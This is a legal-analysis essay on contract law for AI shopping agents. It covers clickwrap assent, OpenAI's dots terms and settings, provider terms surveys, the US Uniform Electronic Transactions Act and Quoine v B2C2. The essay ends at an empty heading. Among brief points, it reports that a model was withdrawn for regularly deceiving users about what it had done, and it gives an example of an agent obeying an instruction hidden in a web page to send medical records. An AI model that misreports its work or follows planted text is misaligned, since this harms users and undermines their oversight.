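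American courts deal with unreasonable terms mainly through the doctrine of unconscionability, which lets a judge refuse to enforce a grossly one-sided contract or clause. California courts generally require some unfairness both in how the contract was made, such as pressure or surprise, and in its content, though a great deal of one can make up for less of the other. In *Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007), a federal court in Pennsylvania applied California law to a man who had clicked to accept the terms of Second Life, a virtual world. It refused to enforce the arbitration clause, partly because the company could freeze his account on its own, while he would have had to go through expensive arbitration.

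This protection has gaps. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court stopped California from treating class-action bans in consumer arbitration clauses as generally unconscionable, so the man with the $500 complaint may have to pursue it alone. A separate rule, in section 211 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, removes a term if the company had reason to believe that the customer would not have agreed if she had known it was there. This rule could help users of AI agents, but courts have applied it mostly to insurance policies.

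Providers also revise their terms and treat continued use as acceptance. Continued use generally counts as acceptance only if the user has notice of the change. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company posted a new arbitration clause on its website, and a customer kept using the service for four years without knowing about it. The Ninth Circuit held that he had no duty to keep checking the website. Even sending the terms may not be enough. Law360's *Unread Arbitration Emails Are Unenforceable, 9th Circ. Rules* reports that the same court would not hold a former Thermo Fisher employee to arbitration terms the company had emailed.

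An AI agent makes continued use harder to interpret. Suppose an agent orders a user's household supplies every week and also sorts her email, and it files the provider's notice of new terms in a folder she never opens. The agent keeps using the service, but that is weak evidence that she decided to accept the new terms.

European law puts less weight on the click. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to her detriment, even if she ticked a box to accept it. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses the same test. Both laws list terms that are likely to be unfair, including terms that bind consumers to conditions they had no real opportunity to learn about and terms that let a business change the contract without a valid reason stated in it.

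In the English case *Green v Petfre* (2021), Andrew Green had clicked to accept the terms of the bookmaker Betfred, which relied on them to withhold £1.7 million that a faulty blackjack game had shown as his winnings. The High Court held that the terms did not cover the fault. It added that Betfred could not have relied on them even if they had, because it had not drawn them to his attention clearly enough and they were not transparent or fair. UK law also treats an arbitration clause as automatically unfair for consumer claims of up to £5,000, so a British buyer of the $900 bicycle could take the provider to court despite having agreed to arbitrate.

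### Can the click authorise a purchase?

If the woman who asked for "the household things we're running low on" ticked a properly designed box, she has a contract with the provider. In the United States, she will probably have to arbitrate any complaint against the provider, and a cap on damages will often be enforceable. The shop will expect her to pay, so these clauses largely decide whether she can recover the cost of the unwanted detergent from the provider. If the sign-up screen was defective, as Grok's was, she can sue the provider in court and the cap doesn't apply. But the shop's claim against her stays the same, because an instruction can confer authority without a contract.

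When the user ticked the box, there was no order, price or shop for her to agree to. The notice needed only to make clear that she was accepting the provider's terms, and a reasonable observer would have concluded that she wanted an account. The assent cases concern whether a contract exists, so they don't settle what an AI agent may buy.

A provider could reply that the contract itself can settle that, for example with a clause authorising the AI agent to place orders for household goods of up to $200 each at any shop where the user has an account. This argument is serious because a principal can give authority in advance and in general words, as people do in powers of attorney, and the user cannot object that she never read the clause. *Berman* also helps the provider. The Ninth Circuit explained that the question was whether the visitors had agreed to any of the terms, not whether they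 knew about arbitration in particular. If the user agreed, the purchasing clause is part of the contract along with the other terms.

The provider chose the $200 figure for all its customers before it knew anything about them, so the figure is poor evidence of what this user wants. A human assistant who knew this would treat $200 as an upper limit and would still use the words "running low" to decide how much to buy. The clause is therefore much better evidence that a $300 order was unauthorised than that a $150 order was authorised. Llewellyn's account supports the same reading, because the user's instruction is the only part of the arrangement she put into words herself, and small print that allowed a year's supply whatever she asked for would undercut it.

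The provider could draft a broader clause making her responsible for every order, whatever its size. But a court would be more likely to find such a clause surprising or one-sided, particularly in Europe. Even with a broad clause, the click covers only the product the terms describe. The users in *Specht* had clicked "Yes" to a licence for Netscape's browser, and most had downloaded the browser together with SmartDownload. The Second Circuit still held that the browser licence did not cover disputes about SmartDownload, which it never mentioned. Someone who accepted a chatbot's terms before it could shop is in a similar position, unless the provider has since validly changed those terms.

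One person's click also does not ordinarily bind another. According to Law360's *Uber Text Doesn't Bind Guest Rider To Arbitrate, DC Circ. Says*, a federal appeals court refused to send an injured passenger's claim to arbitration because his wife had requested the ride and he had never created an account. If the detergent user's husband types an order into her AI agent, her click does not prove that he accepted the provider's terms or make his message an instruction from her.

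The provider's position is much stronger if the user fills in the details herself. Suppose the sign-up page has blank fields, and she enters household supplies, $60 an order, this shop only, until the end of the year. She has now identified a task, a spending limit and a counterparty, so an order for $55 of detergent from that shop would probably bind her. She might still dispute that she wanted a year's supply, just as the assistant with a $100 cap still had to choose sensibly between couriers. But the authority would come from the details she entered, and she could have given it by typing them in a message an hour later, without ticking any box.

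## What the terms for AI agents say: OpenAI's dots and other products

OpenAI's service terms for dots, the AI agents it offers in ChatGPT, make the user responsible for what a dot does and leave her to decide, through her messages and settings, what it may do. The terms don't set a spending limit or let the user fill one in when she signs up, though a provider could write its terms to do either.

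### How dots work

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026. Riley (2026) explains in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each dot has its own cloud computer, which the user can open at any time to see what it is doing. The user gives the dot a goal, and it works toward that goal without direction at every step. It can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins and, with permission, can work directly on the user's laptop. A dot with no task looks for ways to help, but its connections to the user's apps are then read-only, so it can't send or change anything. One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

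At first, only subscribers to OpenAI's more expensive plans could use dots. On 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced their release on the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan worldwide, including in the UK and the European Economic Area. In one of its examples, a dot notices a $300 price cut on a television the user has just bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

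Dots can also shop. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes the digital wallet that OpenAI launched for US Pro subscribers on 13 November. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that US Plus subscribers got the wallet on 2 December, and that dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager.

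### Section 14, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) took their current form on 13 November, the day Wallet launched. Section 14, on "Dots and Agentic Features", has three short clauses. Each could give a dot authority, determine who bears a loss, or impose a duty on the user.

Clause (a), headed "Responsibility", first says that the user decides what "access, authority, and instructions" to give her dots. This sentence grants no authority itself but implies that she will grant some by other means, which suggests that OpenAI does not regard acceptance of the terms as the grant. The clause then makes her responsible for the actions dots take and the content they share "on your behalf". That allocates risk, and a person can accept a risk without authorising the act that causes the loss. For example, someone who rents a car may agree to pay for a dent that a stranger puts in it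 without giving the stranger permission to dent it.

The words "on your behalf" are ambiguous. OpenAI could read them as covering whatever a dot does while working for the user. The user could answer that they cover only attempts to do something she wanted. On that reading, a dot that emails her medical records to a stranger because of an instruction hidden in a web page is not acting on her behalf. American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a standard contract against the company that drafted it, so the narrower reading has a fair chance of being accepted. That reading would not help the woman with a year's supply of detergent, though, because the order was plainly an attempt to do what she had asked.

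The clause also does not make the user *solely* responsible. OpenAI uses that word elsewhere in the same document, for example for actions users take through connected apps. Its absence from section 14 gives a user some room to argue that OpenAI shares responsibility when a dot malfunctions, but a court might equally attribute the difference to loose drafting.

Clause (b), "Oversight", requires the user to supervise the dot in a way "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes giving clear instructions, setting appropriate limits and reviewing what the dot does and sends. Agency law puts the main duty of care on the agent, and a principal who gives vague instructions has broken no promise to anyone. Under clause (b), a user who types "the household things we're running low on" may have broken a promise to OpenAI to be clear. OpenAI attaches no penalty, so the clause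 would probably matter most as a defence. If the user complains about the detergent, the company can reply that she never set a limit.

It is hard to say how much review is "appropriate". People use an always-on AI agent to free up their time, and a user who checks every calendar entry gains little. But she should presumably check an invoice before it goes to a client.

Review also depends on honest reporting. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), OpenAI announced the day before the launch that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as much better aligned. Still, if a user reads a dot's report, finds nothing wrong and later learns that the report was false, she has a good argument that she did the review the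 clause requires.

Clause (c), "Purchases and payments", mostly lists the user's duties. She must have permission to use any account or payment method she provides, so she can't connect her husband's card without his permission. She must also give "appropriate purchase guidance", monitor her accounts and promptly report errors to her bank or payment provider. One sentence allocates risk by making her responsible for "transactions made on your behalf".

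The duty to raise errors with the bank directs complaints about a bad purchase away from OpenAI. A bank may be able to reverse a payment, but it did not choose the detergent and has no record of why the dot did. The closest thing to a spending limit in section 14 is "purchase guidance", which the user has to supply. OpenAI does not promise the user anything in return in that section.

None of the three clauses authorises a purchase. Section 7(b) of the same document, on connected apps, does contain an express authorisation. It says that by using or enabling an app, "you authorize and instruct us to send your App Data" to the company behind it. That permission covers only a transfer of data, and the user gives it to OpenAI, not to the software. Section 14 has no equivalent for buying things. OpenAI, or a shop citing the terms, might argue that a user who accepts responsibility for transactions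 must have allowed them. This argument seems weak, since the permission would then extend to any goods from any seller at any price, and few people who ticked the box could have meant that.

### What the settings add

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users define what a dot can do on its own through a feature called Custom Rules. Riley reports that any action that could touch the user's accounts or share information must first pass a separate OpenAI check called auto-review, and that a monitoring system can pause or stop a dot over a safety concern. The user can also pause the dot.

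Custom rules and auto-review both restrain the dot, but only custom rules are evidence of authority. The user writes a rule such as "ask me before spending more than $50" to set out what she wants, so it counts towards actual authority just as a typed instruction does. Auto-review is OpenAI's software checking a proposed act, so it can't create authority, just as a bank's fraud check doesn't authorise a cheque. It may matter in a dispute between the user and OpenAI, because if the check passed an absurd order, that is some evidence that OpenAI was careless.

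A user's approval of a particular purchase is stronger evidence than either, because someone who has seen the item and the total and confirmed the order on her phone has expressly authorised that purchase.

xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, the help page for a rival AI agent, explains in more detail how approvals can turn into standing permission. The bot carries out most actions on its own. When it needs the user's consent, it shows a card with the proposed operation and its inputs, and some cards warn that the act can't be undone or will share her data. If she chooses "Allow once", the bot acts and saves nothing. If she chooses "Always allow", it also saves a rule for similar actions. An action that matches one of her "Ask first" rules always produces a card.

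"Always allow" is much more plausible as a grant of continuing authority than the click at sign-up, because the user presses it while looking at a real transaction. It is harder to tell which later purchases are similar enough to be covered. A user who presses it for a $12 box of dishwasher tablets has probably approved next month's box, but may not have approved $90 of detergent from the same shop. A court would want to know how the saved rule was worded and whether the user ever saw it.

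xAI also tells users that text from an email or a web page does not count as their request. A planted instruction gives the bot no authority in agency law either, although the software may still fail to recognise one.

The layers affect a purchase in different ways. Suppose a dot is about to spend $140 on a year's supply of detergent. The terms make the user responsible for the order but don't show whether she wants it. She gave the dot access to the shop by connecting her account, and her instruction shows that she wants household supplies but not how many. A custom rule requiring her approval above $100 would hold the order until she approved it. If an approval screen then appears, she sees this particular order and its price for the first time.

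### When the terms and the settings conflict

If OpenAI's service terms conflict with its general terms of use, or with another agreement between the user and OpenAI about the services, the service terms take priority. This rule, in the opening paragraph of the service terms, covers only agreements, and the paragraph does not mention product settings.

The settings themselves are partly ranked, and in effect the strictest control prevails. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that app permissions determine when ChatGPT can read from a connected account or act on the user's behalf, but do not override an employer's workspace policies or change what the connected service allows. If an employee lets ChatGPT send email from her work account but her employer has blocked this, ChatGPT still can't send it.

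No such rule covers a conflict between a user's setting and the contract. If a user sets her dot to ask before every purchase and it buys $300 of office chairs without asking, the dot had no actual authority to buy them because she had withheld it. OpenAI could still cite clause (c) and her responsibility for transactions made on her behalf.

Her best reply is the first sentence of clause (a), which left it to her to decide what authority to give. The rule was her decision, and it would mean very little if she also had to answer for purchases it forbade. She could add that OpenAI promised in its safety post to help "keep important decisions in your hands". OpenAI would answer that it warned her that dots can make mistakes and told her to monitor her accounts. She seems to have the stronger argument in a dispute over the chairs, because the failure was in a control that OpenAI supplied and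 she used as intended. The furniture shop, which never saw the rule, can still expect her to pay if courts treat the dot as her tool.

A setting can also permit more than the user now wants. Suppose she has a rule that allows supermarket orders, then types, "Don't buy anything this week, we're away." The later message overrides the rule, so a dot that follows the old rule and orders milk acts without authority.

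The opposite case causes less trouble. If a Grok Bot user with an "Ask first" rule types "just buy it, don't check with me", a card will still appear, according to the bot's documentation. She may have already given authority, but responding to the card takes her only a few seconds.

### X and the Loyal Agents survey

Other companies similarly put the risk of automated acts on the user. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) says that users are responsible for their use of the social network's services, "including features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". The terms took effect on 9 October 2026, and X says that anyone who kept using the service from that date agreed to them. X told users that they "may" see a notification in the app. The rules that apply to other revised terms also determine whether continued use binds someone who saw no notice.

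X's summary has nothing comparable to OpenAI's duties of oversight or its clause on purchases. But where the law permits, the updated terms also waive jury trials and keep an existing ban on class actions. A user who opens the app on 9 October therefore accepts responsibility for any loss an automated feature causes and gives up two ways of contesting it.

The broadest comparison comes from the Loyal Agents project, which reviewed the consumer terms of four AI products as they stood on 19 April 2026, using four categories. The first covers terms that expressly deny any agency or fiduciary relationship (a fiduciary has a legal duty to put the other person's interests first). The second covers terms that shift risk to the user without accepting duties of loyalty, which the survey calls "implicit risk allocation". The third covers terms that do neither. In the fourth, which the project advocates,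 the company volunteers defined duties to its users, such as loyalty, care or seeking confirmation.

All four products fell into the category of implicit risk allocation, and paying for a subscription made no material difference.

| Product | Date of the terms | Main provisions the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | 8 October 2025 | User responsible for inputs and actions; no warranty; a cap on Anthropic's liability |
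| OpenAI's ChatGPT | 1 January 2026 | User bears the risk of using output and of relying on it as professional advice |
| Google's Gemini | 22 May 2024 | No warranty; liability capped at $200 or twelve months' fees, whichever is greater |
| xAI's Grok | 10 April 2026 | Use at the user's sole risk; liability capped at $100 or fees paid, whichever is greater |

The caps can be small compared with what an AI agent can spend. If the man with the $900 bicycle could prove that the provider was to blame for the $500 overspend, he could recover at most $200 from Google or $100 from xAI for a free product. If he had paid $30 a month for a year, either cap would rise to $360, assuming that all his fees counted, which would leave him $140 short before the cost of bringing a claim. Such a cap is easier to defend for a chatbot that gives a poor answer than for software that can charge the user's card.

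xAI's April terms also forbade users to employ Grok for "high-stakes automated decisions" affecting matters such as safety or legal rights. A prohibition of this kind can work as another allocation of risk. If a user lets the software sign a lease and the lease turns out badly, xAI can reply that she should not have used Grok for it.

The terms for business customers are more explicit. OpenAI's business agreement says that "OpenAI and Customer are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors", and xAI's enterprise terms have a similar clause. Loyal Agents found no such denial in any of the four sets of consumer terms. It had initially attributed OpenAI's clause to the consumer document, but later corrected its report.

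The contrast matters less than it may appear to, because a court can disregard a no-agency clause, as it can in a franchise contract, and a company does not become a consumer's legal agent merely by leaving the clause out. The clause also covers only the relationship between the provider and its customer. Riley reports that OpenAI has previewed specialist dots, which an employer can give their own identity and credentials for a single job, such as procurement. A supplier that takes an order from one of these dots can argue that the employer led it to trust the dot, and OpenAI's statement that the company is not the employer's agent does not rebut that argument.

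Still, a consumer who wants to hold a provider responsible is slightly better off without the clause. Stern and Greenwood argue in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that a company which operates a buying agent for its customers may itself be their legal agent, with a fiduciary duty to them. A court would consider, among other things, how the customer configured the software and what terms she accepted. OpenAI fits the description of an operator fairly well, since it runs dots on its own cloud computers, checks their actions and can stop them. But section 14 assigns supervision to the user and doesn't include an agreement by OpenAI to act for her, so a court would probably want clearer evidence that OpenAI consented to do so.

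Stern and Greenwood also found that some providers of buying agents already state an agency relationship in their terms, because agency law is familiar and can make liability clearer. The four products in the survey are general-purpose assistants, so they are a poor guide to the whole market. A company that sells only a shopping service may have more to gain from promising loyalty.

OpenAI's newer terms have made the survey partly out of date. In April, Loyal Agents described OpenAI's consumer terms as allocating the risk of using ChatGPT's output, such as bad advice. Section 14 extends this allocation to what dots do, including the money they spend. The survey also classed the service terms as a business document, but the November version applies to anyone who has accepted the general terms of use, including consumers. ChatGPT would probably stay in the same category, since OpenAI has given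 users more responsibility and does not accept a duty of loyalty in section 14.

Loyalty may become a more practical concern as providers find ways to charge for AI agents. Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in the US on 8 September 2026, and most of its uses are free, according to Riley. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. A human buying agent who took a commission from the shop would ordinarily need the principal's informed consent. With a cut of each sale, Meta would earn more when Muse's users buy more, though this need not lead it to favour one shop over another.

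### What one instruction authorises

Suppose a Plus user in the US accepts OpenAI's terms, connects her email and adds a card to Wallet, but sets no custom rules. On Tuesday she types, "Book me a hotel in Chicago for Thursday night." Her inbox has a message about a meeting in the city centre at 9 a.m. on Friday. The table lists some things her dot might do next and whether she has authorised them.

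| Act | Source of authority | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Send relevant data to the connected email service | Section 7(b) of the service terms | Stated |
| Reserve one room in Chicago for Thursday | Her instruction | Stated |
| Read the message about the meeting to choose an area | The connected inbox and the task | Implied |
| Pay an ordinary price with her card | The card and the task | Implied |
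| Pay $900 for a suite | None | Absent |
| Enrol her in the hotel's loyalty scheme | None | Absent |
| Email a colleague to say where she is staying | None | Absent |

Some entries in the table could change with the facts. If her inbox showed that she always books suites at that price, the agent might have implied authority to spend the $900. A non-refundable rate is harder to classify. With the stay only two days away and the meeting fixed, many people would take one to save $40, but a careful assistant who could reach her by text would probably ask.

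Wallet's approval screen can provide express authority where none was stated before. If the user sees the suite and the $900 total and approves them with her fingerprint, she can hardly deny authorising the purchase. But her approval covers only what the screen showed her. If it listed the room and the price but not the cancellation policy, the agent's authority to book a non-refundable rate would still have to be implied.

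The dot might instead use a password manager to sign in to a travel site that already stores her card. The payment might then not go through Wallet, and whether it needed separate approval would depend on auto-review, because she has set no rules.

The terms she accepted authorize only one of the seven acts, the transfer of data. Yet clauses (a) and (c) make her responsible for any of the seven that the dot carries out on her behalf, including those marked absent. The email to her colleague may be the hardest of these to put right. If it reveals a trip she wanted to keep private, she has no payment to dispute with her bank, and clause (a) makes her responsible for what her dot shared.

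## When the AI agent itself clicks "I agree": electronic-agent statutes and Quoine v. B2C2

Most online shops require new customers to accept their terms, and an AI agent that buys from many shops will often have to do this for its user. Suppose the woman's usual shop has run out of dishwasher tablets. Her AI agent finds another shop, opens an account in her name, ticks a box marked "I agree to the Terms of Sale", and orders tablets and a bottle of detergent for $38. The terms include an arbitration clause, which she never sees. The bottle leaks and ruins her kitchen floor. She sues the shop, which asks the court to send the case to arbitration.

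A user whose AI agent clicked "I agree" while buying goods can argue that the software made the contract and she did not. She can also argue that, even if she bought the goods, she never agreed to arbitrate. American statutes defeat most of the first argument but leave the second to ordinary contract law. *Contracting by Agent*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, analyses the second argument but cites no ruling on terms that an AI agent accepted. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, by Melcher, Culp and Harned, cites none either. A trial court may have decided such a case in 2025 or 2026, but for now the answer has to come from older law about simpler software.

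### The Uniform Act and the E-SIGN Act

The main statute is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model text that every state except New York has enacted in some version. It stops people from rejecting a contract or signature merely because it is electronic, but doesn't change the substance of contract law.

Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to electronic records, without review by an individual. Software that registers with a shop and places an order meets this definition. The official comments call an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it, and the name does not make it a legal agent. The definition also covers the shop's checkout software, so the Act treats even a human's order on a bookseller's website as an "automated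 transaction".

Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions "or the resulting terms and agreements". The woman's AI agent and the shop's checkout software could therefore make a contract while she slept. According to the comments, the programming and use of the machine supply the intention that contract law requires. But section 14 provides only that a contract *may* be formed this way, and its last paragraph leaves the terms to other law. She can't escape the contract merely because she never saw the terms, but the shop must still show that they became part of it.

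The shop must also show that the click was hers. Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person", which the shop can prove in any manner, for example with a login record or a code sent to her phone. The section itself doesn't mention software. The comment does, and counts the acts of a person's electronic agent as her own. It gives three examples of purchase orders that bear someone's name:

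- one that she types herself;
- one that her employee types "pursuant to authority";
- one that her computer issues, having been programmed to reorder goods when inventory data fall "within particular parameters".

The reordering computer closely resembles the household AI agent, but the comment doesn't address a computer that goes outside its parameters or an employee who exceeds his authority. The drafters' introduction states bluntly that the actions of machines "will bind the user of the machine" whether or not a human reviewed the transaction. The shop would cite that introduction against the user, who would cite the comment's examples. Section 9 also treats attribution separately from legal effect, which depends on the context and any agreement between the parties. The shop could therefore prove that the click was attributable to the user and still lose on its legal effect.

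Under section 101(h) of the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, so long as the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't say when an action is attributable, which leaves that question to state law. A user therefore can't avoid a contract just because software made it, but can still argue that the software's act wasn't the user's own. The rule matters most in New York, which hasn't enacted the Uniform Act, because states can displace the federal rule by enacting it.

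The purchase of the leaking bottle should be "legally attributable" to the user on either view of AI agents. If the software is a tool, she used it to shop. If it is a legal agent, buying from another shop was a reasonable way to restock. But when the software has broken a limit, the two views disagree, and the words "legally attributable" don't tell the court which to follow.

### The arbitration clause she never saw

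The notice test depends on what a reasonable person would have seen on the screen, but no person was looking when the agent clicked. The shop will say that it showed its terms clearly beside a box, that the box was ticked, and that it could not tell whether a person or an agent had ticked it.

Comparing the AI agent to a human assistant helps the shop. An assistant sent to buy from a new shop can hardly do so without accepting its terms, so the assistant has implied authority to accept them. That authority should cover the terms people ordinarily meet in such a purchase, which in American consumer contracts often include an arbitration clause. A state also can't require the user to mention arbitration specifically. In *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017), relatives with powers of attorney had signed arbitration agreements for nursing-home residents. Kentucky's highest court required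 a power of attorney to expressly cover giving up the right to go to court, but the US Supreme Court held that a state can't impose such a rule on arbitration.

Implied authority has limits, as with the business manager who had authority to bank a cheque but not to accept the release printed on its back. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a shopping agent that buys a suitable replacement product under terms that turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. Someone sent to buy a product has no reason to think the task includes a monthly commitment. The user would have a good argument that the subscription was unauthorised, even if ticking the same box bound her to arbitrate a dispute about the product.

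*Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson 2025) offers the shop a more direct argument. It proposes that whoever deploys a bot has actual notice of a site's terms when the bot copies pages that include them. The proposal is aimed at companies that collect training data from websites whose terms forbid it. Such a company chose to collect the text and can search its copy. The woman's AI agent also loaded the terms, but she may have no copy and no reason to look for one, so it is much harder to say that she had actual notice. The shop has a better argument that the software had authority to accept the terms.

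The customer could still argue that the clause is unconscionable. Courts usually respond that the customer had a chance to read the terms. FBT Gibbons thinks this response is weaker when software completed the checkout and the user never saw the page. But the firm concedes that the terms are no more one-sided because software accepted them. In states that require both an unfair process and unfair terms, a clause that would bind a customer who clicked for herself will therefore often bind a customer who used an agent. The shop can also argue that she chose not to visit the page when she sent software to it.

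Melcher and colleagues suggest that developers build AI agents that pause and show the user the terms before accepting, or at least log the terms and show them afterwards. A pause would largely resolve the question of the agent's authority, because the user herself would agree. A log is less useful to the shop. It might support ratification if she reads the terms and keeps ordering, but not if she reads them after the bottle has leaked and closes the account.

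### Whose mistakes section 10 covers

An AI agent might order 100 boxes of tablets when the user wanted one. Section 10(2) of the Uniform Act lets individuals undo some errors in electronic records sent between the parties. A customer who types 100 instead of 1 on a shop's website can avoid the order if the site gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. She must also promptly tell the shop once she learns of the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. According to the comments, a confirmation screen that sets out the order is enough to remove this right, so most modern shops face little risk from it.

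The right does not cover the user with 100 boxes, because the error must be one "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". Her own AI agent placed the order, so she made no error in dealing with the shop's software. The Act's official comments confirm this reading: an error by the electronic agent is a "system error", which falls outside the second paragraph.

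| Who erred | Example | Rule in section 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A human buyer | She types 100 for 1 on the shop's website | Paragraph 2: she may undo the order if the site gave no chance to correct it |
| The buyer's AI agent | It orders 100 boxes when she wanted one | Paragraph 3: the law of mistake and the parties' contract |
| A human seller | He types $40 for $400, and a buyer's AI agent accepts at once | Paragraph 2: he may undo the sale if the AI agent gave no chance to correct it |
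| Either side, where both had agreed to use an error check | The shop skips the check, which would have caught the error | Paragraph 1: a buyer who did use the check may undo the order |

The third row shows that the right can work against a user. If a user's AI agent buys a used bicycle from a private seller who mistyped the price, the seller is the individual and the AI agent is the electronic agent of another person.

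State versions differ slightly. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record* uses the standard wording. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* covers "an error made in dealing with" another person's electronic agent and omits "by the individual". A Nevada user could argue that this includes her AI agent's error in dealing with the shop's checkout software. The wording allows this reading, though the legislature may only have cut words it thought unnecessary. The argument also helps her little in practice, because an AI agent that clicks past a confirmation screen has probably had the opportunity to correct the error.

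Her remaining defence is mistake. When only one party was mistaken, American courts generally release her only if she did not bear the risk of the mistake. They also generally require that enforcement be unconscionable, or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. An order for 100 boxes from a new household account might give a shop reason to know, but a year's supply of detergent probably would not, since some people buy in bulk.

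A shop might write into its terms that every order placed by an AI agent is final. Under the fourth paragraph of section 10, the parties can't agree to exclude the law of mistake. But under the third paragraph, the court also looks to the parties' contract, so a clause placing the risk of software errors on the buyer could count against her. The comments leave any conflict between the contract and the law of mistake to other law.

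### Trades at 250 times the market rate

The most detailed judgment on mistakes in contracts between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also the main trader supplying it with offers. B2C2, an English company, traded there using software designed by its director, Maxime Boonen. When the software could not find enough offers on the exchange to calculate a price, it used one that Boonen had set in advance, which was 10 bitcoin for one ether (another cryptocurrency).

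On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program to match. The program lost access to outside market prices and stopped placing new orders. By 19 April few offers were left. The exchange's software wrongly classed two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them from the cheapest offers available, which by then were B2C2's fallback offers.

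The programs made 13 trades at or slightly below 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which would normally have sold for around 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made filled orders irreversible.

Quoine relied on another document on its website that allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that the document was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users enough notice. Professional traders who left their trading to software still had to receive notice of new terms. This is some help to a user whose AI agent keeps using a shop after the shop has quietly changed its terms.

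Quoine's main defence was mistake. It argued that the two customers believed they were buying near the market price and that B2C2 knew or should have known this. Four of the five judges rejected the defence, holding that the customers had made no mistake about the terms because both programs had worked as designed. The customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would function properly, which did not make the contracts void at common law.

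The majority also considered what B2C2 knew. Nobody at the company was aware of the trades when they happened, so the judges asked whether the programmer, Boonen, had known, or should have known, that only someone acting by mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a mistake. They would also have counted anything that he or others running the program learned before the contracts were made. On the evidence, Boonen wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 from unexpected events, and he thought trades at 10 bitcoin unlikely. The trial judge had found his programming opportunistic but not sinister. The contracts stood, and Quoine was liable for cancelling them.

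Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought it artificial to judge the trades by what Boonen had in mind when he wrote the program. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could only have seen the trades as the result of a gross error. B2C2's own reaction supported this view, since Boonen emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have let Quoine undo the trades because nobody else had yet relied on them.

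The majority's approach has advantages on an exchange, where a buyer may resell within seconds and traders need to know that a deal is final. Those advantages are much weaker for 100 boxes of tablets still in a warehouse, because the shop can check an odd order before it ships and no third party is waiting for the goods. Mance's test seems better suited to household shopping than to the market in which he proposed it. American law is also closer to Mance's view on one point, since it can release a party from a contract because of a mistake about a basic assumption, even if the mistake did not concern a term.

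Even the majority's reasoning would not protect every seller. If a shop listed a $12 box of tablets at $1,200, expecting that only a malfunctioning AI agent would buy it, the person who set the price would have the knowledge and purpose that Boonen lacked.

### Programs that do not follow fixed rules

*Quoine* concerned deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The Uniform Act's drafters also had preset programs in mind. An AI agent built on a language model may search for different products or choose a different shop when given the same instruction twice, so a user could object that neither the case nor the Act was meant to cover such an agent.

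The objection is weak against the Uniform Act's basic rules. The definition of an electronic agent does not require fixed programming. According to the Act's official comments, AI might let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and courts may then interpret the definition to recognise the new abilities. The comment on section 14 is harder to apply because, under that comment, the necessary intention comes from a machine's programming and use. The woman used the software but did not program it. Her instruction shows that she intended to buy household supplies, but it is poor evidence that she intended any particular contract.

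The objection is stronger against *Quoine*. The majority could treat Boonen's knowledge as B2C2's because his program could do only what he had told it to do. Suppose a shop's AI agent accepts an order for 100 cases from the woman's AI agent, though their messages make plain that she wants 100 tablets. Neither the shop's owner nor the engineer who trained the model, who works for another company, knows about the order. Under the majority's test, perhaps nobody has the relevant knowledge, even though the error is obvious. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses this gap in Singapore's law of mistake. The trial judge in *Quoine* had expected the law to develop for a computer that might be said to have "a mind of its own". Mance's test needs less adjustment, because it depends on what a reasonable person would have concluded from the messages.

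It is fairer to hold someone to what software does within limits she set and understood than to ask only whether the software is deterministic. A language model can be set to give the same answer to the same input every time, and its user still couldn't predict what it would buy. A program that picks a random price between $10 and $12 is not deterministic, but its owner knows the worst price it can pick. The *Quoine* majority came close to relying on such limits when it described the traders as content to accept what their programs did, at least within their "programmed parameters".

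### The UNCITRAL Model Law

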